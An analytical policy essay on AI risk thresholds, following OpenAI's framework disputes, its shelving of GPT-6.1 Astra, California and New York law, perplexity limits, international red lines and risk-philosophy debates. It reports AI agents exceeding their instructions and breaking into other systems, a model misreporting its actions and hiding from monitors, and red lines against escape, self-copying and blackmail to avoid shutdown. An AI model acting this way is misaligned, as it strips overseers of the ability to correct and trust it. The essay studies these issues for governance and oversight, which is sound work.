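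OpenAI could defensibly argue that the 2025 rule required a halt only until it had *specified* the standards, and that the controls it listed in August did so. On that reading, the rule required little. OpenAI described its controls in some detail but didn't state how much risk could remain once they were in place. It chose the safeguards when it already had a Critical model to release, then judged for itself whether they were sufficient. Koessler and colleagues had warned that developers in this position have an incentive to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable.

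The critical reading is therefore right about the rule, although the favourable reading is right that OpenAI did more than publish a new document. Outsiders also have limited means of enforcing the rule. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so breaking one of those practices would not necessarily break the law.

There is also a dispute about who was assessing catastrophic risks at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which did this work, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and quotes OpenAI's response, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.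 The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin's article was updated on 18 August.

The two sides seem to agree that separate leaders handle separate risks, but to disagree about whether this still amounts to a team. The 2023 framework made the Preparedness team responsible for testing models, forecasting risks and sending a monthly report to the company's leadership and board. The 2025 version gives the formal duties to the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership, so the reorganisation need not have broken any rule. Constantin is concerned that no single team now considers all the risks together. That could matter for a model like Astra, where hacking ability, misbehaviour and weaker monitoring make one another more dangerous.

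### The model that missed the bar

OpenAI paused training again in late September, hours after disclosing that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It expected to need further pauses as AI developed.

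On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated model planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Jain said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authority and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The combination is worrying because a person can correct an agent that exceeds its authority only if it reports having done so.

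Much less is known about the standard itself. The 2025 framework suggests that a developer could argue a model is safe if it shows "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception, but gives no figure. OpenAI said it had raised its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face break-in, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have passed a few months earlier. Jain's explanation compares the model with its predecessor, but doesn't establish whether the model had to be no worse than the last one or stay below a fixed maximum.

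A rule of "no worse than the last model" can block or allow the same model, depending on how the previous one performed. Suppose the new model exceeds its authority in 3% of tests. The rule blocks its release if the previous model did so in 2% of tests, but allows it if the previous model did so in 4%. A fixed limit of 2.5% would block it either way.

Shelving the model is still better evidence of restraint than releasing Astra, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks. Jackson credits the company for this, noting that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He objects that no private company should make such a decision, since a rival under the same pressure might choose differently. However, OpenAI shelved the model because of its behaviour, and the Critical threshold for cybersecurity measures only capability, so a framework based on capability alone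 would have missed the problem.

OpenAI planned to keep working from the same base model and correct the faults. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Safety cases before training

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed a stricter rule for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, each document would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that makers of self-driving vehicles present to regulators. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of model misbehavior.

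This would move the decision earlier. At Hugging Face, the harm occurred before anyone was considering a release, so a check just before release would have come too late.

A simple safety case might claim that a training run is very unlikely to damage anyone else's computers. Suppose the developer estimates a 1 in 100 chance that the model tries to break out, a 1 in 100 chance that the isolation fails if it does, and a 1 in 10 chance that the monitors then miss it. If the failures are independent, the overall risk is

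1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/100,000.

But a model clever enough to defeat the isolation may also be good at fooling the monitors. If the monitors missed such a model half the time, the risk would rise to 1 in 20,000. A useful safety case would have to test the layers together as well as one by one. British nuclear inspectors similarly worried that backup software might fail along with the original.

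OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. Its proposal also lacks the limits on acceptable risk that those industries have. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, has to show that catastrophic failures are rarer than a limit set by a regulator. Without such a limit, an AI developer could argue carefully that the risk is 1 in 20,000 and still not know whether that is low enough. OpenAI has separately called for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

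On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described its safeguards at three stages. During research, it keeps models in isolated environments. Before and during use inside the company, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After release, it also has to protect against misuse by the public. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that training is done offline and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

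For research workloads, OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. That is a large improvement on allowing staff half an hour to investigate, but a person or an automated monitor must first give the instruction. They may never do so if the model hides what it is doing, as Astra sometimes could when told to.

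## California and the proposals for common limits

OpenAI and Anthropic judge their models against limits they wrote themselves, so a model that one company withholds might be acceptable to the other. California and New York have passed laws that apply to every large developer, and since September 2026 politicians, AI companies and the UN's human rights chief have called for stricter common limits. California's law defines a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the dollar value of damage, but lets each company decide what probability of a catastrophe is acceptable.

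### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In its findings, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may also pose a significant catastrophic risk one day.

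The Act defines a *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

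Suppose one model contributes to ten separate cyberattacks on hospitals in a year, each of which kills 40 people. Another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a biological attack that kills 60. The first model is linked to 400 deaths a year and the second, on average, to

60 × 1/1,000 = 0.06.

Yet only the second poses a catastrophic risk under the Act, because no single hospital attack causes more than 50 deaths. The Act also does not make a 1 in 1,000 chance unacceptable. Its definition gives no probability, and the closest term it uses is "material". A developer that put the chance at 1 in 10 would have to explain how it managed the risk, but the Act sets no numerical limit that would bar it from releasing the model.

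A draft from the summer of 2025 set the figure at 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Lowering it to 50 extended the law to smaller disasters but did not change how likely any of them may be. According to the same analysis, the bill set no particular standards for companies' safety plans.

Large developers must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and they must comply with it. This makes a voluntary commitment legally binding, but a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

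Late amendments softened the duty. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a September analysis for the California Assembly (2025). The new maximum is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm. Companies send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models.

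The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) makes the best case for this light approach. It argues that rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while delay could leave people exposed to serious harm. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first. Companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices, and officials check their claims. The need for evidence is a good reason to delay choosing a number, but the companies' own numbers apply in the meantime.

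New York's RAISE Act was at first stricter than California's law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. One remaining difference is that New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

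| Bill | Harm that counts | Limit on how much risk may remain |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | No release at "unreasonable risk" |
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | None; developers set and publish their own |
| RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | No release at "unreasonable risk" |
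| RAISE Act as amended (from 2027) | Close to SB 53 | None; developers set and publish their own |

"Unreasonable" is also vague, but it would have let a state argue in court that a company had taken too great a risk even if the company had followed its own framework exactly.

### What California may do next

SB 1047 would also have required developers, before training a model, to build in the ability to shut it down completely, according to the California Legislature's summary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom revived parts of the bill two years later, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave officials until 16 November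 to recommend changes to the law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models.

Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. Four outside experts had advised on them.

| Subject | Current law | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets a baseline for all developers |
| Independent testing | Not compulsory | Compulsory during training, development and deployment |
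| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report most within 48 hours |
| Emergency shutdown | No specific state power | Developers show that they can shut models down; the state can order them to |
| AI that designs AI | No limit | Developers disclose the computing power they use for it; the state can cap it |

Nothing in the right-hand column is law. In September, Newsom signed two related bills that set up a system for approving independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for those organisations. The rest needs new legislation, which legislators could introduce from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown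 powers.

The baseline would be the biggest change, because the state would take over a decision that companies now make. But the Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), doesn't specify a tolerable level of risk. The state would refer to national and international standards, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The main American framework and Europe's draft standard both let the regulated organisation decide what risk is acceptable, so a baseline that copied them would leave the decision with the companies.

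The shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) explains that officials have several layers of intervention in mind. Any such scheme works best for models that run on the developer's own computers, because the developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

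Officials also considered who pays the testers. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. Under the recommendations, the state would license auditors and perhaps assign them to companies. Two other recommendations would restore much of what legislators had cut from SB 53 a year earlier, by protecting contractors who report problems and widening the range of reportable incidents.

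The cap on recursive self-improvement is the least defined proposal. The governor's office describes the danger as a model that designs its successor "without human input". A cap with that wording might not apply if 1,000 AI agents designed, trained and tested a new model and one engineer approved the plan, because the approval would count as human input. A limit on the share of research that AI leads would be harder to evade. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a company near a cap could reclassify AI-led work as human-led.

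Supporters mostly argue that companies shouldn't assess themselves. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on the report, said an AI company's cafeteria gets more oversight than its models. Becerra said trust comes from verification, "not pinky promises". Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI praised the guidance on shutdown powers and what he called a ban on recursive self-improvement, although the governor's summary describes only a power to cap it. These comments come from Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). They are all favourable, as expected from an article that drew on the governor's press releases.

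Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation. Cuéllar had helped write the Carnegie report before joining Anthropic.

The strongest opposition comes from the federal government. Kuang reports that President Trump wants AI development to speed up because of competition with China, and that he called the idea of a slowdown a "conspiracy". In an executive order of December 2025, he had argued that 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and told the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. This objection applies more strongly to a cap than to a reporting rule, because a company can send California a report from anywhere but might move research to another state to avoid a limit on it. Still, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, by the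 state's count, and most would find it expensive to leave.

### Waiting for imminent danger

A federal law would avoid 50 sets of state rules, but the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would have made it much harder to stop a model. Politico published the confidential draft in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

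Suppose testers conclude that a model has a 5% chance of enabling a deadly biological attack within two years. Many people would find that risk intolerable, but a judge could reasonably hold that the attack is not imminent, because it will probably never happen and may be two years away if it does. NIST's advice to stop when significant harm is imminent has the same weakness. Under the original RAISE Act, the state could have argued that the risk was unreasonable regardless of when the attack might come.

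Involving a court makes sense because a shutdown could interrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on a model, and an official might order one by mistake or to punish a company. But a judge can review a decision quickly without waiting for imminent danger. If agents are already attacking other computers, an official could stop them first and defend the decision in court the next day.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since published his own principles for legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include evaluators inside companies with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A speed limit is closer to California's cap than to a last-minute court order.

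### A yardstick from OpenAI

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far *superintelligence*, AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind careless ones. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, although OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

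Their suggested yardstick is **perplexity**, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it a week earlier. Language models learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Suppose a model reads the start of a sentence and gives the three words that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. To find its perplexity, multiply the probabilities, take the cube root because there are three words, and divide 1 by the result:

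1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, the cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, and 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4.

The model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between four equally likely words. A model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a *minimum* perplexity.

According to Cornelißen's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called *loss*, and measures it on its own source code. The log figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The second column assumes natural logarithms, the usual convention.

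| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative capabilities, which OpenAI expects |

A developer can measure perplexity before the later stages of training and use it to forecast how strong the model will be. Perplexity also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considered it a much better measure than computing power for this reason, but wasn't sure it was the right one for setting a pace. Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a good candidate to be one of several measures.

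On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

First, loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Kaplan compared loss with an index of overall capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures for four OpenAI models.

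| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the figure by adjusting what a model trains on or how they format the test. The choice of test text matters as well. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on routine code and 1.2 on difficult code. If the test is half routine, its overall loss is

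0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.70,

which breaks a limit of 0.75. If only 40% of the test is routine, the loss is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.80, and the same model complies. Companies that each test on their own private code can compare how fast their losses are falling, but not the losses themselves. A shared test would solve that problem and create another, because once the text circulates, models may train on it.

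Third, a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. The worry is plausible, since OpenAI paused some of its own reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face break-in.

Pachocki had suggested basing limits on loss "and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than the objections make them seem. Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and offers to share data with OpenAI and others. His list covers more of the danger, but using several measures leaves more room to argue about whether a model has crossed a limit.

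Perplexity also has a problem that better data wouldn't fix. Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but language models surpassed people at predicting the next word years ago, when they could match people at little else. A loss of 0.70 therefore doesn't show how far a model exceeds human ability at research, persuasion or hacking. Someone would have to decide how far above human ability is unacceptable, and then find the corresponding loss.

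OpenAI leaves that decision to society. As Constantin points out, it hasn't proposed a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. It does suggest in its essay that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That test is promising but awkward for OpenAI, which released Astra after finding it harder to monitor than its predecessor. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first draft, but a limit that loosens as safety methods improve won't restrain companies if each one judges its own improvement.

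### Red lines between countries

Some campaigners want to ban the worst outcomes outright rather than measure risk against a common standard. In September 2025, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement.

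Some of the organisers' examples are uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, impersonating people and controlling nuclear weapons. Governments can ban these by punishing whoever does them, much as the EU bans certain practices. Other examples are things an AI system might do itself, such as copying itself without permission or resisting shutdown. Banning these behaviours requires a test for them, because a developer may not know what its model will do.

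The American government opposed international control from the start. In the same week, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

A year later, governments still had no agreement. On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged the countries that develop AI or belong to its supply chain to set red lines. "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged, but where is the action?" he asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He suggested that an AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. By the first criterion, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were already too powerful.

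Türk's first criterion is clear, but if it became a rule, it would reward developers who test less. Suppose a model escapes in 1 of every 1,000 test runs. A developer that runs 100 tests has about a 10% chance of seeing an escape (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), while one that runs 5,000 has a 99% chance. The careful developer would have to withdraw a model that the careless one could sell. A workable rule would have to set the number and difficulty of the tests and a maximum escape rate.

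Older treaties give some support to the objection that a red line changes little without a test or an enforcer. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors and relies on governments to police themselves. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspectors, who confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. The biological treaty still had some value, because it made such weapons shameful and gave other countries grounds to object when evidence emerged.

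Türk's appeal to the supply chain suggests a possible way to enforce limits. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so their governments could block sales to a developer that didn't admit inspectors. They would need the cooperation of the United States, where most of the leading developers and chip designers are based.

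## Technical or political: the dispute over who should decide

OpenAI has proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability, with society choosing the limit. Specialists are best placed to estimate how much harm a system might cause, but it is less clear that they should decide how much harm other people must accept. Scholars have argued since the 1950s about whether the two tasks can be separated and who should do the second.

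### Estimating a risk and accepting it

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), by a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, makes the classic case for separating technical from political judgments. Some critics suspected that regulators were adjusting their estimates of cancer risk to suit decisions they had already made. The committee distinguished *risk assessment*, in which scientists estimate the harm, from *risk management*, in which officials weigh that estimate against costs, benefits and public concerns. But it advised against moving the scientists to a separate organisation, because they need to know what the officials have to decide.

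The distinction makes disagreements easier to settle. In the hospital example, someone who doubts that nurses miss one excessive dose in 20 can ask for better data, but someone who thinks one serious injury a year is too many has to argue about values.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) applies the same idea to AI. It proposes that the public, rather than engineers or companies certifying themselves, first decide what failure rate is acceptable. International standards bodies would then turn that rate into technical requirements. The first stage is the hard one because, as the paper acknowledges, uses such as emergency response and urgent medical triage have no consensus on an acceptable rate and no accident record from which to derive one.

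### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that values enter the estimate too. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that people would want far more confidence that a drug was free of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis **inductive risk**.

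Suppose that missing a real danger is *k* times as bad as raising a false alarm. If the probability of danger is *p*, precautions are worthwhile when

*p* × *k* > (1 − *p*) × 1, which gives *p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

If missing a dangerous model is four times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should act once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 20%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. Two companies with identical evidence could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Faced with similar doubts about whether a model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic concluded that its model had not, while OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra. The evidence and the thresholds differed, but the companies also seem to have weighed the two kinds of error differently.

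Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. But Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists have to choose what to accept before they have a probability to report. One of her examples is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists had to judge whether growths in rats' livers were cancerous. Different pathologists later examined the same slides and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting the borderline cases as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous.

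Tests of AI models involve similar choices. Suppose a company gives 100 novices a difficult laboratory task with a model's help, and another 100 the same task without it. Thirty people in the first group succeed, compared with 20 in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points, so the company can truthfully report that it found no statistically significant effect. The usual threshold for significance limits false alarms to 5%, but if the model actually raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, a trial of this size will miss the effect more than 60% of the time. Tolerating a much higher risk of a missed effect than of a false alarm is strange when the model might help someone make a weapon.

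Rudner and Douglas are right that no estimate is entirely free of values, but officials can still make most of the decision themselves by choosing the conventions before the test and requiring developers to publish the whole interval rather than just a verdict. The 1983 committee similarly recommended written guidelines for assumptions that science could not settle, such as how to extrapolate from high doses in animals to low doses in people.

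A precise probability can conceal the value judgements behind a threshold. At the AI Action Summit in 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, brought together people from AI companies, government bodies and older industries to discuss thresholds for frontier AI. The participants acknowledged that thresholds are "laden with value judgements", according to OECD.AI's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*.

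### Whether to trust the public's fears

Some scholars think the public misjudges risk and would give experts more say in the decision. Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, made this argument in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He described a dispute over a waste site in New Hampshire that was already mostly clean. Spending another $9.3 million would have let children safely eat small amounts of its soil on 245 days a year instead of 70, although the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer blamed a cycle of public alarm, reaction from Congress and over-cautious regulation. He proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants, insulated from politics, set priorities across agencies.

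The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Risk and Reason* (2002) that people neglect probability when an outcome frightens them, and that cost-benefit analysis can correct for this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, fear led many Americans to drive instead of fly, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 of them died on the roads as a result.

The psychologist Paul Slovic gave a different account of the public's views in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. Ordinary people could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their idea of risk also included whether people had chosen the danger and could control it, and whether it might kill many at once. Slovic considered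 these concerns legitimate.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy, went further in *Technologies of Humility* (2003), arguing that formal risk models tend to leave out whatever is hard to measure and that experts should also ask who will be hurt, who benefits and how anyone can know. Suppose two factories each cause one death every ten years on average, but the victims at the first are well-paid employees who know the danger and could work elsewhere, while those at the second are children at the school next door. Anyone who counts only deaths will rank the factories equally, though most parents would disagree with that ranking.

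One way to tell a mistake from a difference in values is to see whether better information changes someone's mind. In the British workshops on self-driving vehicles, people became more willing to accept the "careful and competent" standard once they understood it. Amsterdam's Participation Council, by contrast, objected to scoring so many innocent people, and a more accurate model would not have resolved that objection.

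Breyer's civil servants would be well placed to correct mistakes, but they have no special authority over values. His argument is also strongest where the experts have good data, as they did about the swamp. Experts have no past AI catastrophes to study, and their estimates differ widely.

### Rights and acceptable risk

Even a well-informed majority might accept a risk that falls mainly on a minority. According to Koessler and colleagues, risk thresholds draw mostly on the principle of utility, which emphasises general welfare over individual liberties. Regulators can adjust for this. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter thresholds for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

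The legal scholar Karen Yeung doubts that such adjustments are enough for fundamental rights. Ziosi and colleagues cite her work on the conceptual and practical difficulties of translating rights violations into risk management terms. Suppose recruitment software helps 500 people find work sooner but wrongly rejects 50 others because of a disability. A calculation of total welfare might favour the software, but each of the 50 has a right not to suffer discrimination, and the benefits to the 500 don't cancel that right.

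Yeung and Nathalie Smuha observe in *The European Union's AI Act* that the EU passed the Act partly because it recognised that the market alone could not protect the EU's fundamental values. Yet the Act lets providers accept residual risks to fundamental rights. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) warns in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes.

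*Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* takes the opposite view and treats the protection of fundamental rights as one measure of risk. A provider's duties would depend on how severe and uncertain the risk is. This is more practical than defenders of rights may think, because no police force can promise never to arrest the wrong person, and courts already allow governments to limit many rights, including privacy, when the limit is necessary and proportionate.

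But a court also considers whether a less intrusive method would have worked and can give the injured person a remedy, and an error rate does neither. Rates of wrongful arrest or rejection are useful evidence about a system, but Yeung's objection is a good reason not to let the company that profits from the system decide which rate is acceptable.

### A survey of 166 experts

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of specialists, conducted in September and October 2024, on who should set limits for AI. Of the 379 people invited, 166 (43.8%) took part. Most of those invited belonged to an OECD network of AI policy experts, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

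| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Participants gave the lowest rating of all 98 statements to the idea that companies alone should set thresholds, although frontier AI companies have mostly written their own. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold (1.44).

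The support for panels is harder to interpret. A panel that represents every group is easy to support because it includes whichever one a participant trusts most. The statement didn't specify who would choose the members or what would happen if they disagreed.

Participants agreed that thresholds need a justification (1.42) much more than they agreed on what it should be. They gave almost equal, moderate support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about revealed preferences (−0.02), the method that Chauncey Starr proposed in 1969. They tended to agree that limits from other industries might not apply to AI (0.82), which makes their support for using those limits seem tentative. For capability thresholds, they preferred threat models (1.05), which describe how a harm could occur.

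People from private companies were neutral about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), while everyone else mildly supported it (0.70).

When asked who should contribute to the decision, participants rated academic and research institutions highest (1.43), followed by civil society organisations, and the general public lowest (0.66). Academics made up about a quarter of those who stated their sector, so they may have overrated their own contribution. Some participants worried that ordinary people lack the technical knowledge to give useful advice.

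Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive rather than authoritative. The sample was small, and only about 127 people answered the question of who should set thresholds. Participants may have understood key terms differently. They also were not asked whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have implied that they were. An accompanying public consultation had only 45 participants, including prominent AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, so it is weak evidence of public opinion.

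### What chance of catastrophe people would accept

An Australian survey from 2025 asked the public more directly. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports the answers of 933 people:

- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%
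- a majority would support even a 50-year delay
- half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer

The answers to the trade-off questions are the most informative, because respondents had to give something up, if only hypothetically. They didn't have to live with the delay, though, and a seriously ill person hoping for a new treatment might answer differently from a healthy one.

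The aviation standard is more difficult to apply. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, but AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If people had a billion conversations a day with AI and each carried that risk, the standard would allow

1,000,000,000 ÷ 30,000,000 ≈ 33 deaths a day,

or about 12,000 a year. If a "flight" meant the release of a new model, the same standard would rule out any model with more than a 1 in 30 million chance of killing someone. Regulators could not turn the 94% into a limit without choosing the unit themselves.

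The figure of 4,000 also depends on contested forecasts. Noetel reports that expert forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. In a later study summarised by the University of Queensland (2026), 272 AI experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years at 10% or more. The two groups may have meant different things by "catastrophe", but all of these estimates are above the 1% that half of the Australians rejected.

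Such answers don't necessarily influence how people vote. In an American poll of 3,008 registered voters in mid-2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Politicians may therefore have little to gain from acting on the public's stated tolerance, and survey answers alone can't replace a decision by someone accountable.

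### Five candidates

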